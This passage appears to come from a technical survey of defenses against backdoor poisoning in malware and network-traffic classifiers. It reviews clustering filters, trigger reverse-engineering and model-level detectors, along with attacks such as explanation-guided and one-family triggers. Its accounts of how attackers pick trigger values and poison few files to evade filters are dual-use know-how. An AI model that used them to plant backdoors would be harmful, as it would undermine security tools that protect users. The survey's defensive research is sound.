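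Finally, researchers should alter real files and traffic rather than feature vectors. For malware, they should change the file itself, run it to confirm that it still does what it did before, and extract its features again. For traffic, they should send the altered packets over a network and compute the flow's features from what arrives. This also catches side effects, such as a change in file size or timing, that a direct edit of the feature vector would miss. It is much slower than editing vectors, so a realistic study may have hundreds of samples instead of tens of thousands. But a few hundred disguised programs that run, each optimized against the whole system, would test a detector better than 10,000 altered vectors that no program could produce.

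## Finding poisoned training samples

Explaining ordinary files did not reveal the toy scorer's backdoor, which added −5 to the score of any file with a particular odd section name. A defender who has the training set has a better chance of finding it by explaining every training file. If the attacker planted the backdoor by poisoning, some of those files must have that section name, and each gets an attribution of about −5 for it. The poisoned files should therefore show up as a group with suspiciously similar explanations.

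Some researchers cluster the attribution vectors to look for such groups. Others use feature importance only to decide which features to search, then look for odd values in the data itself. Nearly all the evidence on malware and network traffic concerns feature importance.

### Clustering the explanations

The best-known case of attribution clustering is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which studied image classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One older type of classifier recognized horses very well, but about a fifth of the horse photos carried a source tag in one corner, and the classifier had learned to use the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". A clean-label backdoor works the same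 way, except that an attacker plants the pattern.

Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has five steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to one small, uniform size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and divide the resulting graph into groups.
4. Use the graph's eigenvalues to judge how many well-separated groups there are.
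5. Have a person look at the groups.

The fourth step relies on a fact about graphs. Let $A$ be the matrix of similarities between maps and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The normalized Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}.$$

If the graph consists of $k$ groups with no links between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues of $L$ are zero. In practice, a few links usually connect the groups, so the first $k$ eigenvalues are small and the next one is larger. A large jump between them suggests that the model produces the same output in several distinct ways.

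For the horse photos, the analysis found four groups: horses with riders, tags on portrait photos, tags on landscape photos, and hurdles and other riding scenery. It also found that a neural network recognized airplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the images. The researchers had missed this when they inspected attribution maps from all 20 classes by hand.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the method to datasets with many classes by scoring how well each class's explanations separate into groups. To test the score, they colored 20% of the training images of one handwritten digit, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. The score was high for six digits. When the 8s were colored, the model tended to mistake other colored digits for an 8, but the explanations formed no separate group.

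Groups can also form without poisoning. In a large photo collection, the two most distinct groups in the class "swimming trunks" were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare chests, which the model should not have relied on.

After finding an artifact, Anders and colleagues removed its influence in one of two ways. The first was to add the artifact to images of other classes and continue training, so that it no longer predicted one class. The second was to find the direction that represented the artifact in the network's inner layers and cancel that direction without retraining. For malware, the first method would mean adding the odd section name to malicious training files.

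Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, tested attribution clustering on deliberate poisoning. They put a small yellow-green sticker on photos of German 50 km/h signs and relabeled them as 80 km/h signs. They divided the attribution maps of the "80" class into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centers, recomputes the centers and repeats. Their distance measure compares the maps' shapes rather than their positions, so it treats two stickers in different places as similar. They assumed the defender already knew which class to check.

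| Poisoned share of the class | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 0% | 46% |

The backdoor worked every time at all of these levels. The method fails at 2% because k-means always returns two groups. If the poisoned group is too small to attract a center of its own, the algorithm cuts the clean images roughly in half. (Activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), applies k-means to a network's inner activations instead, and found only 21% of the poisoned images at the 5% level.)

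These images had false labels, so the sticker was the only reason to call them "80". Schulth and colleagues report that their method also beat activation clustering on clean-label attacks, but in those attacks the attacker distorts each image so that the network can't easily use its real content. A poisoned benign program still has all its ordinary evidence of harmlessness, so an explanation may attribute less of the classification to the trigger.

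A search found no tests of attribution clustering on poisoned malware or network traffic. The closest work is a detector by Sharma and colleagues, which models the SHAP values of network flows but looks for flows altered at test time.

Poisoned samples are probably harder to find among software than among photos. Legitimate software also forms many tight groups, such as programs built with the same installer. A person can recognize a source tag in a photo at a glance, but a group of EMBER explanations might point to a hashed bin that several function names share. If the attacker picks trigger values that many clean files also have, those files will get similar attributions and be grouped with the poisoned samples.

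### Three filters for unusual samples

The alternative is to search the feature values directly. Most of the malware studies compare the same three filters.

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a sample from the rest. Each tree in the forest picks a random feature and a random cutting point between that feature's lowest and highest values, and repeats this on each side of the cut until the samples are alone. Suppose most files have between 3 and 10 sections and one has 31. A random cut between 3 and 31 falls above 10 three times out of four, and isolates the odd file at once. If $h(x)$ is the number of cuts needed to isolate sample $x$, and $c$ is the average number for a dataset of that size, the anomaly score is

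$$s(x) = 2^{-\mathbb{E}[h(x)]/c},$$

where the expectation is over the trees. Scores near 1 mean that a few cuts are enough.

An isolation forest can pick out poisoned files even when thousands of them share the same trigger. No cut on the trigger's features can separate these files from each other, but each tree normally uses only a small random sample of the data, 256 items by default in common software. If 2% of the files are poisoned, each tree gets about five of them, and a few cuts separate those five from everything else.

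Spectral signatures look for the direction in which the samples of one class vary most. Let $a(x_i)$ be the vector that represents sample $i$, $\hat a$ the average vector and $v$ the direction of greatest variation. The suspicion score is

$$\tau_i = \bigl((a(x_i) - \hat a)\cdot v\bigr)^2,$$

and the defender removes the samples with the highest scores. In the original method, the vectors come from an inner layer of a neural network.

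Density clustering finds regions where many samples lie close together and treats sparse regions as gaps between clusters. Unlike k-means, it doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. The malware studies use HDBSCAN, a version that can handle clusters of different densities. Poisoned files should form a tight cluster because they share the trigger's values.

Anders and colleagues showed why clean labels make these searches harder. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 images in which a quarter of the airplanes carried a small grey patch but kept their correct labels. They trained another with the patch on 10% of all images, each falsely labeled "airplane". Spectral signatures found the falsely labeled images with an AUC of 1.0, but the AUC for the correctly labeled airplanes with the patch was barely above 0.5. This is because the method detects images that don't belong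 in the class, such as a frog among the airplanes, and not the patch itself.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because mislabeled samples made up about half of the "airplane" class. But the basic problem also applies to malware, where a poisoned benign file really is benign.

### Searching only the important features

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) ran the main malware experiment in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. They added a trigger to 6,000 benign files, which is 1% of EMBER's 600,000 labeled training files and 2% of the benign ones. They restricted the trigger to 17 features that their software could edit in a real Windows program. When they edited real files and ran them, the benign ones stayed benign and 61% to 66% of the malicious ones still worked, which is enough for an attacker with many files to choose from.

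The researchers used SHAP to find features with a strong influence on the model, then chose values for those features to form the trigger. In the simpler attacks, they chose each value independently, for example one that hardly any file has. After three or four features, no clean file matched the combination. In the stealthier attack, they chose values that already occur together in benign software, so hundreds or thousands of clean files matched the trigger.

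For the defense, they assumed that the attacker would use influential features, and ran the filters only on the 32 most important ones. A rough calculation shows why this should help. If features are independent and scaled to a variance of 1, the squared distance between two unrelated files averages 2 per feature, or 4,702 over all 2,351 features. Two poisoned files have the same values for the trigger's 17 features, which lowers the average by less than 1%, to 4,668. Over 32 features that include all 17, the average is 64 for unrelated files and 30 for poisoned ones.

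The table gives the results for LightGBM, the type of decision-tree model that EMBER's makers use as their baseline.

| Trigger values and filter | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Clean files removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values, isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 41% | 0.8% |
| Rare values, spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 41% | 29% |
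| Rare values, HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 41% | 26% |
| Blended values, isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 17% | 16% |
| Blended values, spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 17% | 21% |
| Blended values, HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 17% | 16% |

The isolation forest was excellent against rare values. It also removed about 4% of the clean benign files, but false positives matter less here than in a deployed scanner because nobody has to investigate them and the training set only gets a little smaller. The loss still does some harm, because the filter removes the most unusual legitimate programs, which are the most important training examples for preventing false alarms on similar software.

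Against blended values, the isolation forest did no better than chance, removing 3.4% of the poisoned files and about 3% of the clean ones. The results were similar for a neural network, where it removed all 6,000 poisoned files with rare values but only 175 with blended values.

Spectral signatures did no better than chance, even against rare values. Severi and colleagues set the filter to remove the top 15% of the benign files, and removing 15% at random would have caught about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned files. HDBSCAN caught more but also discarded a third of the clean files.

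Choosing the right features was essential. With all the features, the isolation forest found only about 1% of the poisoned files in EMBER, none in Drebin and 12.5% in Contagio, a collection of PDF files. The forest picks the feature for each cut at random, so a trigger that uses 17 of 2,351 features is involved in fewer than 1% of cuts.

The blended attack was stealthier than the simpler one but succeeded less often. Some of its success also didn't come from poisoning, because malware that copies typical benign values can evade even a clean model. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, using a neural network trained on unpoisoned EMBER data. Changing eight features chosen in the blended way let 74% of the malware evade detection. Those features weren't limited to ones that are easy to edit in a real program, so the figure is probably too high for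 real attacks. Removing every poisoned sample from the training data would not stop this kind of evasion.

### Growing a clean training set

A filter that removes unusual files evaluates each file separately. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a later defense that groups the files into clusters, then identifies the clusters that a model trained on trustworthy data predicts poorly. It is designed for any type of classifier and for defenders who don't have a separate set of verified clean data.

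**Reduce the features.** The defender trains a decision tree on part of the data and keeps the features that best separate malicious from benign samples. A tree measures this with entropy. If a share $p$ of the samples in a group is malicious, the group's entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure group. The best features lower the entropy most. The researchers kept 4 of about 1,100 features for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for Windows files. The ranking describes the dataset as a whole and doesn't use SHAP, so explanations of individual verdicts play no part in this defense.

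The defender clusters the samples labeled "benign" by their reduced features, using a density-based method called OPTICS. Only these samples need checking, because a clean-label attacker who wants malware to be classified as benign has to poison that class.

The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on it together with all the malicious samples. If the model gives a benign file in another cluster a probability $q$ of being malicious, the file's loss is $-\ln(1-q)$, so a file with $q = 0.1$ has a loss of 0.11 and one with $q = 0.9$ has a loss of 2.3. The defender adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest average loss to the training set, retrains the model and repeats this until the set includes 80% of the clusters. Poisoned clusters should come last, because the trigger has put unfamiliar values into the features that matter most.

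The defender can drop the remaining clusters, or keep them and overwrite their most important features with values from randomly chosen samples in the clean set.

An experiment on one poisoned dataset supports the idea behind the loss test. The researchers examined the 20 clusters with the highest loss, out of about 700, and one of the 20 was poisoned. The loss on the poisoned cluster stayed high when they added any of the clean clusters to the training set, and fell only when they added the poisoned cluster itself. Testing every cluster this way would require training a model for each, so the gradual procedure serves as a substitute that takes less computation.

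The researchers tested the defense on CTU-13 traffic from one botnet and on a tenth of EMBER's training files. The traffic attacks came from *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), and the malware attacks were the simpler ones from the earlier study. The table shows attack success rates for models built from decision trees.

| Data and share poisoned | No defense | Discard | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
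| CTU-13, 0.5% | 86% | 6% | 11% |
| CTU-13, 1% | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| CTU-13, 2% | 86% | 0% | 9% |
| EMBER, 0.5% | 25% | 6% | 26% |
| EMBER, 1% | 34% | 7% | 25% |
| EMBER, 2% | 59% | 21% | 68% |

Discarding clusters worked well on both datasets. Patching was almost as good on traffic but gave little or no protection on malware.

Discarding clusters reduced accuracy moderately on the traffic data. The F1 score, which combines the share of malicious samples the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, ranged from 86% to 96.5% across five poisoning levels. With a rule that removed fewer clusters, F1 stayed near 97%. On EMBER, discarding and patching both gave an F1 of about 98%, but the false positive rate was about 2.1% with discarding and 1.6% with patching, a difference of 4,000 to 5,000 false alarms per million benign files.

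These figures don't hold for neural networks. On CTU-13, the defended network's F1 was only 46% to 65%, and between 11% and 32% of the poisoned samples remained in the training set. A botnet detector with that F1 would be of little use even without a backdoor.

The defense was also weaker against triggers made to resemble benign traffic. The attacker generates these triggers with a Bayesian network, which models how the features depend on one another, so the poisoned samples keep the usual relationships between features. With the tree-based model, the defense treated between 31% and 65% of these samples as clean, compared with under 3% for the plainer trigger.

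Severi and colleagues also tried the gentler rule on these triggers. It flags a cluster if adding it to the training set lowers the model's loss on that cluster unusually sharply. This hardly helped on network traffic. With 2% poisoning, the generated triggers succeeded 51% of the time without the defense and 46% with it. Even the plainer trigger still succeeded 53% of the time.

On EMBER, however, the same rule worked against the blended attack that had defeated the isolation forest. At 4% poisoning, discarding the flagged clusters cut attack success from 49% to 1.5%, averaged over two runs. This is the best result against blended malware triggers in any of these studies. But the rule that worked best on malware was a poor choice for traffic, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily tell which rule to use.

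Patching made the blended attack more successful. At 1% poisoning, it rose from 9% to 36%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The researchers describe, but didn't test, an adaptive attack that builds the trigger from a mix of important and unimportant features. The poisoned samples would then be less likely to form a cluster in the reduced data, although the backdoor would probably also be weaker. How much weaker is critical, because the defense depends on the backdoor becoming too weak to be useful to the attacker.

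### What stealth costs the attacker

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, measured part of that drawback. They kept the trigger's features fixed and varied only their values. They attacked LightGBM models at a 1% poisoning rate, using 20% samples of the labeled training data from EMBER 2018 and from the 64-bit Windows files in EMBER2024. They then used an isolation forest on 32 features to remove the most unusual 2% of the samples.

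The table gives averages over three runs. In each run, the attacker poisoned benign files that resemble malware, which makes the backdoor stronger.

| Trigger values | EMBER 2018, attack success | EMBER 2018, poison found | EMBER2024, attack success | EMBER2024, poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Often found together in benign files | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
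| High, but within the normal range | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Low influence, with support from co-occurring values | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |

The success rates are for models trained on all the data, before any filtering, which matters most in the top row. The filter removes all the poisoned samples from the 97.9% attack, so after retraining, that attack should fail almost completely, as it did in the 2020 experiment. The filter removes none from the 86.9% attack, so it shouldn't weaken that attack at all. An attacker who expects a filter would therefore choose the attack with the lower success rate before filtering.

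The filter is still worth running because it takes little compute and rules out the strongest attack on the 2018 data. But an attacker who switches to values that occur together loses only 11 percentage points of success on that data. Stealth barely reduced the attack's success on EMBER2024, where one choice of values succeeded 98.9% of the time and the filter found only a tenth of the poison.

If such a filter finds nothing, that is also weak evidence that the training data are clean. Removing 2% of the samples at random would remove about 2% of the poisoned ones, and the isolation forest did no better against some of these triggers. A vendor that tested its filter only against the strongest attack would measure a 100% detection rate but learn nothing about the attacks the filter misses. The useful measure is how often the attack succeeds after filtering and retraining, with the trigger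 values that suit the attacker best.

Attacks were much less effective when they poisoned randomly chosen benign files. Under this condition, attacks using values that occur together succeeded 47% of the time on EMBER 2018 and 7% on EMBER2024. The attacker's choice of files therefore matters as much as the choice of values.

The other two filters showed the same pattern as the isolation forest. Spectral signatures found 59% to 98% of the poison for the most conspicuous triggers, far more than in the 2020 experiment. This may be because Utomo and colleagues scaled the features first. Without scaling, a feature with huge values, such as a timestamp in the billions, can determine the direction of greatest variation by itself.

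All these attacks took place in feature space. The researchers limited the trigger to features that are fairly easy to edit, but they didn't build any programs, so some feature combinations may be hard to produce.

### When only thirty files are poisoned

All the filters above look for poison that makes up at least 0.1% of the training set, and usually 1% or more. Tian and colleagues showed that an attacker can need far less. They selected the benign files that were least typical of benign software according to the model, and gave them trigger values from nearly empty parts of the feature space. On EMBER, 30 poisoned files among 300,000 benign ones got more than 99.9% of the triggered malware past a neural network. In one experiment, a single poisoned file was enough, which leaves no cluster for a filter to find.

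They then tested eight defenses on models poisoned with 30 EMBER files or 100 Android apps. Only two of the eight search for poisoned samples:

| Filter and data | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, EMBER | 0 of 30 | 6,839 |
| Isolation forest, Android | 0 of 100 | 500 |
| Activation clustering, EMBER | 2 of 30 | 39,343 |
| Activation clustering, Android | 0 of 100 | 6 |

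Tian and colleagues contrast the isolation forest's failure in their tests with its success in the 2020 study. The results don't really conflict, because Tian and colleagues appear to have run it with default settings on all the features, and the 2020 study had also found only about 1% of the poison when it used all the features. They didn't test the version limited to the most important features.

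That version would probably have struggled too, at least on Android. The trigger's features there were not among the 100 that pointed most strongly toward "benign", either before or after the poisoning, so a search of the top 16 or 32 could easily have missed them. This is the strongest evidence against using feature importance to narrow the search, because the 2024 defense relies on the assumption that triggers built from unimportant features usually fail, and this one succeeded almost every time.

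Of the other six defenses, two inspect the finished model for signs of a backdoor and four try to make the model less sensitive to it. The most effective of those four was a training method that limits each sample's influence on the model and adds random noise. It restored detection of triggered malware to at least 96% on EMBER but lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 86%.

Tian and colleagues had more success when they removed the empty regions that the trigger uses. For each numerical feature, they took the range containing the middle half of the values and set a limit on each side at three times the range's width beyond it. Values outside these limits were moved to the nearest limit. If the middle half of all files have between 2 and 5 writable sections, for example, a file with 60 would count as having 14. They then merged values that few files had with neighboring values. After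 this compression, the network's accuracy on ordinary EMBER files stayed at about 99.2%, although the false positive rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%. A small number of poisoned files no longer created a backdoor, even though the attacker knew about the compression and selected the files and values from compressed data.

With 2,000 poisoned files, the attack still succeeded 59% of the time. The isolation forest now found 1,862 of them, but it also removed 206,043 clean files, about two thirds of the benign training data, and accuracy on ordinary files fell to 88%.

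The Android features are either present or absent, so there are no extreme values to clip. The researchers instead dropped every feature that occurred in fewer than 1% of the apps. The attacker could still build a trigger from the remaining features, and 300 poisoned apps got 96% of the triggered malware past the model. The isolation forest found 53 of the 300.

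## Recovering triggers and flagging backdoored models

A company that buys a trained malware classifier usually doesn't get the training data, so it can't search for poisoned samples. It has only the model, some files it trusts and the files that arrive later. It can wait for an input that carries the trigger and examine that input, look for side effects of the backdoor in explanations of clean inputs, or search for a pattern that acts like a trigger. Researchers developed these approaches on images, and most of them are much less effective on malware.

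### Pasting the suspicious region onto other inputs

A backdoor trigger has to work on many different inputs. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turn this into a test. If one part of an image dominates the verdict, they copy that part onto other images and see whether it dominates those too:

1. Cut the image into segments, run the model on each, and note the two other classes that it recognizes most confidently.
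2. Compute a heatmap for the predicted class with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that scores regions instead of single pixels. Keep the area that scores at least 15% of the maximum.
3. Make further candidate regions by subtracting the areas that support the other classes. If the heatmap covers both a face and a trigger in the corner, this should leave only the corner.
4. Paste each region onto 100 clean images and count how many switch to the suspicious image's class.
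5. Fill the same area with random noise instead, and record how confident the model is.
6. Compare both numbers with those for clean images, and flag outliers.

The noise step controls for large regions, which can change the model's prediction just by covering the object in the picture. In that case, noise of the same size should also make the model less confident. A small trigger changes the prediction, but noise in its place has little effect.

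| Model and attack | Attack images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored face recognition, square trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Backdoored road-sign detector, flower trigger | 85% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary photo classifier, adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| The same classifier, printed patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues attribute the weak result on road signs to that network's coarse heatmaps, which mix the trigger with its surroundings.

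They also designed patches to fool the photo classifier without showing up in the heatmap. At the best balance between the two goals, about 10% of attempts achieved both. However, the attack optimized a weighted sum of the two goals, which can make a detector look safer than it is. A clearer weakness was that semi-transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image could escape detection and still fool the classifier 90% of the time.

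The equivalent for malware would be to copy the values of the features that pushed a file toward "benign" into known malware and count how often the verdict changes. In the toy scorer, the odd section name lowers any score by 5, and no malware scores above 2.5 without it, so adding the name always changes the verdict. Adding the 700 benign strings does too, because they also bring every possible score below zero. A pattern that works on all malware could therefore be a backdoor or just a feature that the model weights too heavily.

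### Looking for the trigger in clean images

SentiNet can't find anything until an input with the trigger arrives. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, try to find the backdoor earlier, using only clean images. In the toy scorer, the plain gradient shows how this is possible, because it is −5 for the section name on every file, including files that lack it. SHAP and integrated gradients give the section name about zero on those files because they multiply a feature's influence by how far the feature is from its usual or baseline value.

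In a neural network, the gradient is less reliable because the trigger may need several features at once, and changing any one of them slightly may do nothing. Huang and colleagues found that some trace often remains. For each class and each of several clean images, they compute the gradient of the class's logit, passing only positive values backward through the network. They then measure three properties of the resulting heatmaps $M$:

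- **Sparseness** is the sum of the absolute values, $\lVert M \rVert_1$. It is low if the heatmap highlights only a small area.
- **Smoothness** is the sum of the absolute differences between each pixel and its neighbors, computed with a standard edge filter. It is low if the highlighted pixels sit together.
- **Persistence** compares the heatmaps of different images. Each becomes a black-and-white map, and an exclusive-or operation marks the pixels where the maps disagree. A low count means that the model looks in the same place whatever the image shows.

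(Taken literally, the exclusive-or of an odd number of identical maps is the map itself, so the formula only makes sense for an even number of images.)

A weighted sum of the three gives each class one number, and a class with an unusually low number is a suspected target. In tests on traffic signs, the suspicion index was between 3.0 and 4.0 for backdoored models and 1.3 for a clean one, with an alarm threshold of 2. The method correctly identified the target class for every trigger size, from 6 to 14 pixels wide. On handwritten digits, the clean model's index was 1.77, close to the threshold.

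Detection depends heavily on combining the measures. In one traffic-sign model, sparseness and smoothness each missed the backdoor when used alone, and persistence alone flagged the right class along with two wrong ones. The weights used to combine them also differed between the two datasets, and a defender without a known backdoored model has no obvious way to choose them.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

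The best-known method doesn't use explanations at all. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat the trigger as an unknown and solve for it. A mask $m$ says how much of each pixel to replace, from 0 to 1, and a pattern $\Delta$ says what to replace it with. Applying them to an image $x$ gives

$$A(x,m,\Delta) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. For each class $t$, the method then looks for the smallest mask that sends a set $X$ of clean images to that class:

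$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x\in X} \ell\bigl(t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the model $f$ predicts class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. The software adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that $f$ classifies at least 99% of the images as $t$.

Every class has some pattern that works, because covering a whole photo with a picture of a dog will make it a dog. A backdoor should make the pattern for its target class much smaller than the others. To decide what counts as much smaller, the method takes the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The anomaly index of class $t$, whose mask has size $s_t$, is

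$$I_t = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Suppose five classes need masks of 12, 50, 55, 60 and 65 pixels. The median is 55, and the distances from it are 43, 5, 0, 5 and 10. The median of those distances, the MAD, is 5, which the constant scales to 7.4. The first class therefore has an index of 43 / 7.4, or 5.8. Any class with an index above 2 and a small mask is suspect.

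In tests by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored image models had an index above 3, while the six matching clean models stayed below 2. The method also flagged 23 harmless classes in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. Checking that model in full took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unpromising classes early.

The recovered pattern can differ from the attacker's trigger. For handwritten digits, it was in the same corner as the trigger but had a size of 12 instead of 16. In two face-recognition models whose attackers had built the trigger around particular neurons, it was in a different part of the image and less than a sixth of the original size. The search finds the smallest pattern that sets off the backdoor, which is enough to flag the model but not to filter out inputs by the trigger's appearance.

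Large triggers are hard to detect because they no longer stand out by size. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse found triggers up to 10 pixels wide, flagged the wrong classes or none for most of the 12-pixel triggers, and missed all the 14-pixel ones. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, add that such searches assume a fixed pattern in the input, so they fail on triggers such as a change in an image's style.

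### Why malware is harder

The outlier test can't work on a classifier with two classes. The median of two sizes is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, for both classes, whatever the two sizes are. NeuronInspect uses the same kind of test and has the same problem.

A malware defender doesn't need to find the target class, since the attacker nearly always wants "benign". The defender has to judge whether the smallest pattern that gets malware classified as benign is suspiciously small, which requires something to compare it with. The smallest pattern that gets benign files classified as malicious is a poor reference, because there is no reason the two should take the same number of changes.

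Smoothness has no meaning for a malware feature vector because the order of its features is arbitrary, unlike the order of pixels in an image. For a linear model like Drebin's, the gradient is the same list of weights for every app, so persistence would be perfect even without a backdoor. Neural Cleanse relies on masks that can take any value between 0 and 1, but most entries in Drebin's format are either 0 or 1, so an analyst has to round the result, and the rounded pattern may behave differently.

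Because some features depend on others, a search over all of them may also return a pattern that no program could have. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 35 of EMBER's 2,351 features can be modified directly, and only 17 can be changed without affecting others. Limiting the search to those 17 avoids impossible patterns, but it misses triggers that attackers with better tools for editing programs could place in other features.

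Even a realistic pattern may not be a backdoor. In the toy scorer, Neural Cleanse would find the odd section name as a one-feature trigger. If the scorer did not use that name, the search would still find a one-feature trigger, because 500 benign strings bring every file's score to zero or below. The section name and the benign strings are patterns of the same size, and only someone who understands the features could say that one is less natural than the other.

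Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) report in *PBP* that a neural network trained on clean EMBER data labeled up to 90% of malware benign when the malware carried a blended trigger from the 2020 explanation-guided attack. A defender who recovered such a trigger from a purchased model would learn that the model had a serious weakness, but not whether anyone had planted it.

### A backdoor that protects one malware family

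Yang and colleagues ran the main test of these defenses on Android malware. They reasoned that malware authors want to protect their own programs and have little reason to protect anyone else's, so they designed an attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, that looks for a trigger that works only together with features the author's own programs share. Other malware with the same trigger should still be caught.

The dataset contained 134,759 benign apps and 14,775 malicious ones from AndroZoo, a large research collection. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer that used the 10,000 most useful Drebin features. The attacker added the trigger to about 100 benign apps, or 0.1% of the training set, and left their labels correct.

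For ten malware families, the trigger got between 74% and 98% of the protected family's samples past the classifier. It also let through between 9% and 66% of the other malware, so the backdoor was often far from exclusive to that family. Accuracy on ordinary apps didn't change noticeably.

The strongest defense in the test was MNTD, which trains a meta-classifier to recognize backdoored models. The defender builds thousands of small "shadow" models, plants random backdoors in half of them, and feeds the same queries to each. The meta-classifier learns to tell from the outputs which shadow models have a backdoor, and the defender then applies it to the suspicious model. In a variant called query tuning, training also adjusts the queries to make the outputs of backdoored and clean models easier to tell apart. For this test, Yang and colleagues trained 4,608 shadow models and used 100 queries.

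STRIP checks individual inputs by mixing a suspicious one with many clean ones and running the model on every mixture. Here, each mixture is the sum of the input's feature vector and that of one of 100 clean apps. If the verdict hardly varies, something in the input may be overriding everything else. STRIP measures this variation with entropy, which is low when the verdicts agree.

Yang and colleagues first tried the defenses on a universal trigger, which makes any malware look benign, to check that they worked on this kind of data. They then tested Jigsaw Puzzle on three malware families.

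| Defense | AUC, universal trigger | AUC, one-family triggers |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD with query tuning | 0.960 | 0.518 to 0.545 |
| MNTD without query tuning | 0.836 | 0.508 to 0.557 |
| STRIP | 0.801 | 0.396 to 0.486 |

MNTD had also done well on EMBER, with an AUC of 0.919 against the stealthiest version of the explanation-guided attack, but it was little better than guessing against the one-family triggers.

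Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in AUC mainly to the trigger's selectivity. This is plausible, because random queries are unlikely to contain both the trigger and the features typical of one family. But some of the fall could come from the much larger search space in the MNTD test on Jigsaw Puzzle, where the defender built random backdoors from all 10,000 features. In the MNTD test on the universal trigger, the defender used only the strongest benign features, which is also where the real trigger came from.

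Another result raises doubts that selectivity fully explains the evasion of MNTD. The trigger for the Cussul family also worked on 66% of other malware, so it was closer to a universal backdoor than a selective one, yet it still evaded MNTD. Testing a universal trigger drawn from all the features and planted at the same 0.1% rate would have isolated the effect of selectivity.

STRIP was weak even before the trigger became selective. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of clean inputs, it caught 3% of inputs with the universal trigger, which is no better than chance. It had to flag 15% of clean inputs to catch two thirds of the triggered ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that adding two sparse vectors creates apps unlike any in the training data, so the verdicts become erratic even with a trigger. STRIP probably also struggles because most of the clean apps are benign, so an ordinary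 benign app mixed with them will get the same verdict each time, as a triggered app should.

Activation clustering uses k-means to divide each class into two groups according to the network's inner activations, and treats a class as poisoned if the smaller group has less than 35% of the samples. It always flagged the malware class, which split into 4% and 96% although the attacker hadn't touched it. In the benign class, the smaller group had 31% to 43% of the samples in clean models and 26% to 44% in poisoned ones, so the threshold couldn't reliably tell them apart. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, k-means was unlikely to isolate the poisoned samples anyway.

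For Neural Cleanse, Yang and colleagues allowed the search to add features but not remove them, and rounded the mask to 0 or 1. They couldn't use the outlier test, so they compared the sizes of the recovered patterns directly:

| Protected family | Features needed to reach "benign", clean model | Same, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 21 | 28 |
| Leadbolt | 21 | 20 |
| Tencentprotect | 21 | 22 |

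The backdoor did not shrink these patterns as it should have. Even in the clean models, adding 21 features changed the verdict on more than 99% of the samples. Getting benign apps classified as malicious took only 6 to 8 features, so the class that the attacker had targeted looked less suspicious than the other.

The failure is partly due to the objective, which is to find one pattern that works on all malware, while the backdoor works best on a single family. Yang and colleagues did not test activation clustering or Neural Cleanse on the universal trigger, so these results don't show whether the two methods failed because the backdoor was selective or would have failed on this data anyway.

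### The same backdoor in real apps

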